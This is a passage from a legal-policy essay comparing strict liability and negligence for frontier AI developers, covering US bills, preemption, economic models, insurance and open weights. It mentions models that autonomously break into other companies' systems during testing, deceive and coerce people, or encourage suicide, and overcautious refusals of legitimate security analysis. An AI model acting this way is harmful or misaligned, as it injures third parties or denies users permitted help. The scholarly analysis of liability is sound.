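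That second test is close to negligence and much easier for a plaintiff to meet than recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. On either account, a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would pay nothing. The bill would help Hugging Face because it does not require hacking damage to be physical. Accounts of the bill's status also differ. Hawley's October 1 press release, carried by Targeted News Service, called it "announced", while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced.

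A week later, Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A statute could do this without strict liability, for example by presuming that the developer was negligent or by requiring it to hand over its records.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, takes a third approach. According to the National Law Review, it would create a federal products liability claim for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability. Deployers could be liable for misusing or altering a system without authorisation, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The bill's strict liability concerns the product, so it would not settle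 whether developing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous.

### Rhode Island and Illinois

A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island Senate, S 358, came closer to treating an AI model like an employee. It would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. It would not have applied if the user had intended the injury or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill did not pass in the 2025 session.

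The Rhode Island bill and the ARCH Act cover nearly opposite problems. The Rhode Island bill addresses harm from models acting on their own, so it might help the victim in the internal-testing case if copied data counts as an injury. It would not help the hospital families, because the attacker intended the harm. The ARCH Act covers disasters, including those caused by deliberate misuse, but not small accidents.

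An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers by limiting suits over "critical harms" from models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that a developer would qualify for this protection if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, and property damage of at least $1 billion.

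These figures are almost the same as the ARCH Act's, but they have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that kills 150 people. Under the ARCH Act, the families would not have to prove the carelessness. Under the Illinois bill, they could lose even after proving it, if the developer had published its reports and had not been reckless. If only 50 people died, neither bill's death threshold would be met, and the families could sue for negligence.

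The table compares what each proposal would do if it became law.

| Proposal | What decides the developer's liability | Internal-testing case | Hosted-model case | Open-weights case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm, regardless of care | No: losses too small | Only above a threshold; criminal misuse disputed | Only above a threshold and within five years |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A defect in the model | Doubtful: mainly data and money | Yes, if weak safeguards were a defect | Yes, if removable safeguards were a defect |
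| Ohm's strict liability proposal | Injury, death or infrastructure damage, regardless of care | No, but his hacking claim could apply | Probably | Possibly, though a stranger altered the copy |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Recklessness or inadequate safeguards | Only if the developer was at fault | Only if the developer was at fault | Only if the developer was at fault |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Conduct that would be a tort or crime if a person did it | Possibly | No: the attacker intended the harm | No: the attacker intended the harm |
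| Illinois SB 3444 | Would shield developers from some suits | No effect: losses too small | Shield possible if 100 people are killed or seriously injured | Shield possible if 100 people are killed or seriously injured |

### The White House prefers lawsuits

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants liability lawsuits, not new rules, to make AI companies careful and keep AI safe. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this approach to lead to conflicts over who pays.

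A government can support lawsuits without supporting strict liability. If the administration leaves existing law unchanged, most victims will have to prove negligence or a defect, and some will have no claim. Stanciuc reports that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents, which is a problem for a policy that relies on lawsuits over them.

On September 29, 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". According to Roll Call, the document makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and describes controls and audits that companies should carry out. A victim probably could not enforce the commitments. A negligence plaintiff could use them as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, but they would add little to a strict liability claim.

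### When federal law overrides state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can override, or preempt, a state's liability rules. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

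A ban on state AI laws would threaten the ARCH Act more than it would threaten a judge-made rule, because the Act singles out AI while the common law covers all abnormally dangerous activities. Dean Ball, who has proposed a private system for governing frontier AI, drafted a federal bill that treats the two differently. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* proposes a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state regulations, but also aims to "clarify and reinforce the common law". Under a federal law like this, a state might lose its AI statute while its courts kept the power to call frontier development abnormally dangerous.

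Whether a federal AI statute blocked strict liability claims would depend largely on how it described the state law it displaced. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal statute barred states from having their own "law or regulation" on boat safety equipment, but the Supreme Court allowed a family to bring a common-law claim over a death caused by an unguarded propeller. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the statute barred state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from federal ones. The Court held that "requirements" included common-law duties, so an injured patient lost his strict liability and negligence claims. A federal AI law that barred state "requirements" could therefore stop courts as well as legislatures from adopting strict liability.

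Federal law can also displace a state rule that conflicts with it, even if no statute expressly bans the rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the Supreme Court held that her suit was barred because it would interfere with that policy. An AI developer could make the same argument if a federal agency had approved its model for release.

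The victim could reasonably answer that strict liability does not forbid the release or require a different design. It only makes the developer pay for the harm, as Chief Judge Fuld said of blasting in *Spano*. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although nuclear safety regulation was a federal matter. It reasoned that Congress had expected state tort claims to continue. Preemption therefore depends partly on whether Congress wants people to keep their right to sue. The AI LEAD Act would preserve much of that right. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would supersede state law only where the two conflict.

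A state worried about a federal ban on AI-specific laws could pass a statute that imposes strict liability for every abnormally dangerous activity without mentioning AI. That would be especially useful in a state such as Texas, whose courts have generally refused to recognise strict liability claims of this kind. But judges would then have to decide whether frontier AI development qualifies.

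## Activity levels, external benefits and insolvency

Whether a state should adopt strict liability depends largely on how developers would respond to it. The main economic argument for the rule comes from Steven Shavell, the Harvard professor who would abolish the common-usage requirement. He argues that negligence liability makes companies careful, but gives them no reason to consider the harm that care doesn't prevent when they decide how much of an activity to do. Critics answer that AI developers also create large benefits they aren't paid for, and that no developer could pay for the worst disasters.

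### The harm that careful companies ignore

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, judges a liability rule by the total benefits people get from their activities minus the costs of care and accidents. He assumes that companies are risk-neutral and that lawsuits cost nothing.

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It can therefore ignore them when it decides whether to blast another site or release another model. A strictly liable company pays for those accidents, so it goes ahead only if the activity is worth more to it than the combined cost of the care and the harm.

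Suppose a developer would earn $8 million from releasing a model, before paying for safeguards. The safeguards cost $2 million and cut the expected harm (its probability multiplied by its size) from $20 million to $10 million. A court would require them, since they prevent more harm than they cost. Under negligence, the developer installs them, releases the model and keeps $6 million. But the release brings in $8 million and costs $12 million in safeguards and expected harm, so society is $4 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would bear the $12 million itself, so it does not release the model.

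A strictly liable developer can usually scale back without stopping altogether. It might run fewer agents at once or test them less often on connected machines. If it raised its prices, customers might use smaller models for routine work. Shavell expects a similar effect in rail freight, where higher charges for dangerous cargo would lead some buyers to choose nearer suppliers or safer materials.

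Strict liability can also improve care, because under negligence a court can penalise only the carelessness it can detect. In one of Shavell's examples, a construction firm keeps an old crane because it knows that a plaintiff would struggle to prove the firm should have replaced it. Under strict liability the firm pays for a crane accident without that proof, so it has a reason to replace the crane. An AI developer makes many choices in which carelessness would be similarly hard to prove, such as how closely its staff read test records.

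In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) adds that negligence requires only established safety practices, whereas strict liability rewards a company for inventing better ones. Suppose $3 million of research would cut the remaining harm in the example from $10 million to $2 million. A strictly liable developer would make $1 million by doing the research and releasing the model. Under negligence, it would make $6 million without the research and $3 million with it, so it would do the research only if it expected a court to find it negligent otherwise.

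Ramakrishnan disputes the premise that negligence law does not cover the decision to release. He accepts that judges do not question how far people drive, but thinks people are much less tolerant of releasing a dangerous AI system. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury that knew all the figures in the example could find the release negligent.

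However, few useful models would be too harmful for anyone to use, and juries rarely know all the figures. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Their lawyers probably expect juries to dislike the unpredictability argument, but a careful developer might still win.

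Strict liability has the disadvantage of giving potential victims less financial reason to protect themselves than negligence does, since under negligence careful companies owe them nothing. Shavell thinks this usually matters little, because people already want to avoid injury and often have few precautions to take, but he makes an exception for risks that are mainly to property. Computer intrusions often fall within that exception, because a potential victim company can do a lot to secure its network and mostly stands to lose data and money. The Third Restatement, which reduces damages by a percentage for the victim's own fault, would preserve more of that company's incentive than the Second Restatement, which ignores a victim's ordinary carelessness.

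### Benefits that earn the developer nothing

So far the example has assumed that only the developer gains from the release. Suppose the release also has $15 million of external benefits, which are benefits to other people who don't pay for them. For example, a patient might recover sooner because a doctor got a better answer, or a rival company might learn from the model's design. The release is now worth $11 million to society, but the developer would still lose $4 million under strict liability, so it still doesn't release the model.

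| | No external benefit | External benefit of $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's result under negligence | Gains $6 million and releases | Gains $6 million and releases |
| Developer's result under strict liability | Would lose $4 million, so does not release | Would lose $4 million, so does not release |
| Society's result if the model is released | Loses $4 million | Gains $11 million |

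Negligence produces the better result in the right-hand column partly by luck, because the developer ignores both the $15 million benefit and the $10 million harm. If the external benefit were only $3 million, the developer would still release the model, and society would lose $1 million.

*A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (Hylton 2008) explains the law's choice between negligence and strict liability by how far people expose one another to similar risks and how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on outsiders. In this model, negligence suits activities whose external harms and benefits roughly balance, while strict liability suits those whose external harms are much larger than their external benefits. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, expressed the underlying idea in 1881, when he wrote that "the public generally profits by individual activity"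 (quoted in Hylton 2024, *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*). Holmes saw no point in making people pay for the accidents that come with desirable conduct.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they do to others, although they receive only part of the benefit they create. He thinks it could also distort which markets they enter. For instance, a developer might sell to businesses but avoid offering a chatbot to the public, because the chatbot might worsen some users' mental-health problems.

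An English judge gave the traditional answer in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), where sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a haystack. He said that a dangerous machine that does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This reasoning is sound if the owner collects nearly all the benefit, but it fails for the cases in the right-hand column of the table, where most of the benefit goes to others.

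The objection therefore depends on how large the external benefits are relative to the expected harm. If a release has $15 million of external benefits, its developer has a good case against strict liability when the expected harm is $10 million, but not when it is $100 million. Nobody has reliable figures for either amount for frontier AI.

### Subsidies and unanswered questions

Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidize the external benefits separately. In his example, a blasting job does $5,000 of expected harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, so its price should rise by $4,000. The price rises by $5,000 under strict liability alone and does not rise at all under negligence. Adding a $1,000 subsidy to strict liability produces the correct $4,000 increase. In the AI example, a subsidy of $15 million would turn the developer's loss of $4 million into a gain of $11 million.

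Weil likewise favors grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial kinds of AI development, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. In his view, letting developers avoid paying for some of the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy.

But a court that adopts strict liability cannot order Congress to fund a subsidy. Shavell concedes in a footnote that, without one, the case for negligence grows stronger as the external benefits grow. His solution is therefore better suited to a legislature, which can pass the liability rule and the subsidy together.

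Ramakrishnan doubts anyone could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. His more original objection is that even a generous general subsidy would leave developers with a reason to suppress particular useful answers.

In one of his examples, a user asks which doses of a common medicine are safe and which are not. Suppose an answer does 10 cents of good on average and 3 cents of expected harm, because a few people will use it to hurt themselves. The user pays a flat monthly fee, so the answer brings in no extra money. A strictly liable developer loses 3 cents by answering and nothing by refusing, and it receives the same subsidy either way, so it will train the model to refuse. To change that, the government would have to pay for useful answers of this kind, and officials would have to decide which answers qualified.

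Under negligence, the developer should pay only if giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan admits that developers facing negligence suits will also be too cautious, because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive. But judges can reduce that effect by dismissing weak claims early.

This argument is strong against strict liability for everything a model does, but weaker against a rule based on abnormal danger, because bad medical advice is not what would make a model abnormally dangerous. The problem remains for knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders. In July 2026, hosted models refused to analyse attack commands for Hugging Face's investigators, even though no court had made developers strictly liable for cyberattacks. Strict liability would give developers another reason to make their models refuse such requests.

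The argument hardly applies to the internal-testing case, where there are no customers' questions to refuse. Testing has an external benefit, since it can reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it, and strict liability would make testing more expensive. A developer could respond by isolating its machines or by testing less. But releasing an inadequately tested model would probably be negligent, which would discourage the developer from cutting back on testing.

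### When the company cannot pay

All these calculations assume that the developer can pay for the harm. A company loses no more than its assets, however large the judgment, and this can make negligence the better rule.

Suppose a company has $30 million in assets, and an accident would cause $1 billion in harm. A precaution costing $500,000 would cut the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Society would save $10 million in expected harm for $500,000, so the company ought to take the precaution.

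Under strict liability, the company does not take the $500,000 precaution. Without it, the company has a 2 percent chance of losing $30 million, an expected loss of $600,000. With it, the expected loss falls to $300,000, but the precaution brings the total to $800,000. Under negligence, the company takes the precaution, because it then spends $500,000 and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, whereas without the precaution it still expects to lose $600,000.

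| Rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with the precaution | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, assets of $30 million | $600,000 | $800,000 | No |
| Negligence, assets of $30 million | $600,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, enough assets to pay in full | $20 million | $10.5 million | Yes |

The precaution is worth more to the company under negligence, where it removes all risk of being bankrupted by a lawsuit, than under strict liability, where it only halves that risk. With assets between $25 million and $50 million, the company would take the precaution only under negligence. A company with more assets would take it under either rule, and one with less would not take it under either.

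The example also assumes that courts never make mistakes. If a careless company had more than a one-in-six chance of winning anyway, its expected loss would fall below $500,000 and it would skip the precaution.

A less obvious assumption is that the careless company pays for every accident, including the half that would have happened even with the precaution. A negligence plaintiff has to prove that the breach caused the harm, so if courts could identify those accidents, the company would not have to pay for them. Its expected loss would fall to $300,000, and it would skip the precaution, as it does under strict liability. Negligence therefore works better here if courts are lenient about causation, as they sometimes are with defendants who were clearly at fault.

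Ramakrishnan gives an example of a company closer in size to a frontier developer, with $5 billion of assets and the potential to cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The company can choose from three safety regimes, which reduce the chance of that catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, 0.5 percent or 0.1 percent. The last two columns of the table add the cost of each regime to the harm that society and the company, respectively, can expect to bear.

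| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

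The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable company would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the two better regimes, depending on how closely the court ties reasonable care to reductions in risk.

His figures support his claim about the advanced regime. If courts require that regime, the company can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would do better to choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. No rule that only makes the company pay after a catastrophe could induce it to choose the comprehensive regime, because even with no safeguards its expected loss is only $100 million. A regulator would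 have to require that regime in advance.

Care is valuable to a nearly insolvent company because it prevents liability. Strict liability takes that protection away, so letting victims sue in negligence as well does not solve the problem. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's chief lawyer could no longer tell managers that good testing would protect the company in court, so lawyers might have less influence over its decisions.

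Insolvency weakens the case for strict liability mainly for small developers and the worst disasters. It matters little for the July 2026 break-in, and the largest developers could probably pay for an attack on one hospital. They could also pay for $1 billion in property damage, the ARCH Act's threshold, but the Act applies the same rule to a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

### Near misses and compulsory insurance

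Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company or stop the courts from functioning. He proposes that courts make companies pay for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been much worse.

He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a trial of a risky drug. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive another $20 million.

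Present law makes this difficult. As Weil acknowledges, punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are wary of awards many times the actual loss. The award here would be 200 times the loss. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and if it chose 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the total would fall by $1.8 billion. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar estimate before anyone has seen the system fail. He also concedes that the method works badly if catastrophes are likely to happen without smaller accidents first.

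Weil's other remedy is compulsory insurance. In the example of the company with $30 million of assets, full cover for the $1 billion accident would cost at least $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The company would therefore spend $500,000 on the precaution to save $10 million on insurance, provided the insurer could check that it had done so. Under Weil's proposal, a developer could deploy a dangerous system only if it could buy insurance or raise enough money to insure itself. Insurers would partly decide which models reached the public. But they could not cover every possible loss, and it is hard to imagine a policy for $1 trillion, for example.

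Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, companies that produce nuclear power must buy insurance up to a limit, and the Act caps their liability there, which leaves the public to bear much of any larger loss. Weil opposes this model for AI, which nobody yet knows how to make as safe as a nuclear plant. The model would help compensate victims of moderate accidents, but the cap would give developers no financial reason to prevent losses above the limit.

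### Innovation and the evidence from vaccines

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the rule might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last is plausible because a developer that has to pay for harm from its customers' products may prefer to control those products and keep the revenue. If so, strict liability could leave fewer independent businesses building on frontier models.

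Shavell responds to the complaint that strict liability discourages innovation by arguing that if an activity stops when those responsible must pay for its harm, it was not worthwhile at that level. This reply fails where the activity has the external benefits described above. Weil argues that if a developer can make its model much safer without losing most of the benefits, the threat of liability mainly pushes it to do so, even if that sometimes means going more slowly. He thinks detailed regulation would hold back innovation at least as much for the same reduction in risk.

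Dean Ball's 2025 framework would instead protect developers from tort suits over customers' misuse if they accept certification by private bodies under government oversight.

Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as evidence that liability can drive a valuable product from the market. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court recounted that suits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. In 1986 Congress restricted such suits and set up a compensation programme. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits that protection with reviving the market, encouraging research and partly stabilising prices.

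The example is a good one because a vaccine also protects people who never pay for it. But the plaintiffs relied on several kinds of claim, including negligence, so the example does not isolate the effect of strict liability. The programme also uses a tax on each dose to compensate people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault. The history is better evidence for limiting and spreading the cost of accidents than for making victims prove carelessness.

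Research on other industries suggests that the effect of liability on innovation depends on its amount. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product research among American manufacturers, and very high costs with less. This finding is consistent with both Weil's view that liability encourages safer designs and Ramakrishnan's fear that it suppresses useful products. The study does not show how high liability costs would be for AI.

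France has had broad strict liability for nearly a century. Shavell describes a 1930 decision in which France's highest court held a store liable after its delivery truck hit a girl, although nobody could show that the driver was careless. French law now generally holds people liable for harm done by things under their control. This makes it hard to argue that strict liability is incompatible with a modern economy, but Shavell offers no measurements of its effect on innovation, and American juries may award larger sums than French courts do.

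### China and open weights

The objection about China is partly that strict liability would stop American developers but not Chinese ones. In the first example, strict liability spared society a net loss of $4 million by stopping an American release. If a Chinese company then publishes an equally capable model and the same people use it for the same purposes, the expected harm is still $10 million, but the American developer forgoes its $6 million profit.

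Strict liability could increase the danger if it drove users towards Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for open weights and cites tests in which their models were much easier than American ones to trick into ignoring safeguards.

The strength of the objection depends largely on which companies the rule covers. The Manhattan Institute notes that American businesses such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks can host models with public weights. If courts treat hosting as carrying on the activity, the rule would also cover Chinese models on those businesses' servers. The objection is therefore stronger against the ARCH Act, which exempts most hosting companies, than against a common-law rule that covers them.

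Neither approach does much about an attacker who runs a Chinese model on his own machines. Weil admits that tort law cannot solve the international problem by itself. He says a treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments would help but may not be feasible. American negligence law has the same weakness, and so do the safeguards that American companies build into their own models. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) presents the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign of how limited developer-controlled safeguards are.

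Open weights are also where external benefits matter most, because a developer collects little from the people who download its model. Suppose publishing the weights earns the developer $1 million, brings others $15 million of benefits and does $10 million of expected harm. Society gains $6 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $9 million and so would keep the weights private. If the expected harm were $40 million, society would lose $24 million, but under negligence the developer would still earn its $1 million unless a jury was likely to find publication unreasonable. The developer's profit before liability is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether publication is worthwhile.

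Courts that followed the gun cases would probably exempt publishers, so Kahn's worry about open-source development applies mainly to statutes like the ARCH Act.

Some harm from publication would escape liability. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI feels pressure to hurry and releases something dangerous. No court would hold Meta liable for that, so he suggests that open-source models may need some direct regulation.

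The Manhattan Institute proposes something close to a targeted subsidy. American labs want an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, they would get it in return for committing to publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would reward developers for the activity that benefits outsiders, without anyone having to estimate what the benefits are worth. However, the exemption would not protect them from tort claims, so a state that made publishers strictly liable could still discourage them from accepting the deal.

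## Proof, secrecy and fairness

Some arguments for strict liability do not depend on how many models a developer releases, and the most common of these concerns proof. The Future of Life Institute writes in support of its bill that "victims can't prove what they can't see," since a few companies keep the important design, training and safety choices to themselves. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also complain that developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability easily after an accident.

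### The precaution nobody can name

A negligence plaintiff has to identify something the developer should have done, and Weil thinks claims will often fail for this reason. In his example, OpenAI does all the standard training and testing before it releases a model. A user then bypasses the safeguards and runs a massive internet scam. Weil expects OpenAI to escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

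Negligence law can be tougher than that, because following common practice is not always enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found it careless to run a tugboat without a working radio receiver, although many tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. But the plaintiffs could point to a device that already existed. When a model fails in a new way, the precaution that would have prevented the failure may not exist yet.

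A plaintiff who does find a lapse must still connect it to her injury. Suppose a developer skipped a round of safety tests, and its model then gave someone dangerous advice. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that the victim would struggle to show that the tests would have prevented the injury, because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies with more examples of courts being lenient about causation. Some courts presume that a victim would have heeded a warning that the company failed to give. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further and would let a jury conclude that a careless act caused an accident if the act was careless because it made that kind of accident more likely.

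A court also does not have to understand everything inside a model. Ramakrishnan points out that judges already decide whether employers trained their staff properly without fully understanding the human brain. They look at company policies, accident rates and managers' decisions. A plaintiff can obtain much of this evidence through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

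But discovery is expensive. Suppose a family has lost $1 million, has an 80 percent chance of proving carelessness, and would have to spend $300,000 on experts and documents. Its claim is worth about $500,000 before trial, so it might accept a settlement of little more than that. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. He thinks the victims of a badly misbehaving model could usually prove carelessness in the end, but the cost lowers their settlements and may stop some from suing.

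Plaintiffs may also struggle to find expert witnesses. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and some probably still own shares. Independent testing organisations rely on developers for access to their models. Ramakrishnan gives the example of METR, where several staff members came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR has published unwelcome findings about OpenAI, but testifying for a plaintiff would strain the relationship more.

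### When the model's behaviour is evidence enough

Ramakrishnan would solve the proof-of-breach problem within negligence law by extending an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what anyone in the warehouse had done wrong, but the court let his claim succeed because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

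Res ipsa loquitur lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. One American version of the doctrine requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this would be little help with AI, because control does not distinguish careless developers from careful ones. He prefers the Third Restatement's version, under which courts ask whether this kind of accident usually happens because people in the defendant's position were careless.

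Under his malfunction rule, a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to the jury without any other evidence of carelessness. She would still have to prove that the model caused her injury, and the jury could decide against her. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

The clearest examples of a malfunction are a chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself, and one that agrees with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting against him, after which he kills her. For less obvious cases, Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions. A court could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, whether it violated a clear expectation about safety, or whether it went against the developer's intentions. Courts could also leave "malfunction" undefined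 at first, as they did with "defect" in early products liability cases.

Ramakrishnan reasons that the developer either missed a serious danger that some precaution would have revealed, or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. But a developer might also run every reasonable test and find nothing. If the model failed in a new way, the developer could cite *Smith v. Lockheed*, where Justice Tamura refused to let jurors infer carelessness from the damage to the well.

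In the internal-testing case, the malfunction rule would help the victim prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, because breaking into another company's systems would be a crime if a person did it. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that its precautions had been reasonable, a defense that strict liability would not allow. The malfunction rule would also help when evidence has disappeared, a problem that was one of Justice Hale's reasons for strict liability in *Siegler*.

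The main gap in the malfunction rule is misuse of a model that worked as designed. In the hosted-model case, the model would probably have malfunctioned if it attacked the hospital despite training to refuse such requests, but not if it answered ordinary programming questions, even if the attacker used every answer. In the open-weights case, the stranger has stripped out the safeguards, so the altered copy does what he wants. Without a malfunction, the families would have to find a specific lapse, such as an alert that the developer's staff ignored or an unreasonable decision to publish. Under strict liability they would not have to, but only if the court first held that the developer was carrying on the dangerous activity and remained liable despite the attacker's crime.

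Legislatures can make fault easier to prove in other ways. The European Union's draft AI Liability Directive would have kept fault-based liability but changed the rules on disclosing evidence. The EU abandoned it in early 2025.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Requiring proof of carelessness can benefit people outside the lawsuit. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) argues that negligence liability affects activity levels through a company's customers, contrary to standard accounts like Shavell's. Negligence suits reveal how companies behave, and customers then buy less from the risky ones. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the threat to a company's reputation deterred it more than the damages it might have to pay.

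A plaintiff who did not have to prove fault would have less reason to investigate a developer's safety decisions. The suits over ChatGPT show what plaintiffs can make public about such decisions. Adam Raine's family alleges that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, to beat a Google release by one day. The family says OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health.

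Strict liability would not remove that reason altogether, because evidence of recklessness can still bring punitive damages. The first plaintiffs to seek strict liability would also need evidence of how much danger remains despite reasonable care, and much of that evidence would come from the developer's files. Negligence suits often settle, and a secret settlement can keep the evidence from the public.

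The malfunction rule has the same drawback as strict liability, since a plaintiff could rely on the model's behaviour without reading the developer's files. Ramakrishnan accepts this partly because he thinks it may be wrong to make a victim with a good claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. That is a good reason, but it also weakens the argument that strict liability would reveal too little.

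### Whether a developer wants to know

Any form of liability can make a company reluctant to look for danger. A test report may help a plaintiff prove that a model caused harm, and may show that the developer knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods have the same incentive not to look for hazards, but regulators can require them to test their products and report what they find. Ramakrishnan worries that AI developers face much less regulatory pressure to do so, although the public depends on them to discover what their models can do.

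Whether strict liability makes this problem worse depends on the kind of information. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a flaw that would cost $5 million to fix but would do $50 million of harm if left unfixed. Without the test, a strictly liable developer expects to pay $5 million. With it, the developer expects to pay $1.5 million, so it runs the test. Under negligence, a developer has the same incentive only if it expects a jury to blame it for not testing.

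This calculation assumes that victims can trace the harm to the model. If they often cannot, a strictly liable developer has a reason to keep fewer records of what its models do, because the records can help victims prove causation and reasonable care is no defence. Under negligence, the developer can also use the records to show that it took reasonable care, as OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit shows.

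Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that a good record of safety management can do this for nuclear operators. They also describe how managers in Japan's nuclear industry formally followed procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Under strict liability, good documentation would still protect a developer against punitive damages and might reduce its insurance premiums, but it would not defeat the claim itself.

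Strict liability therefore seems better at encouraging tests that could prevent an accident, while negligence seems better at encouraging records that could explain one. A legislature could improve either rule. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages if a developer that injured someone did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

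### Who should bear the loss

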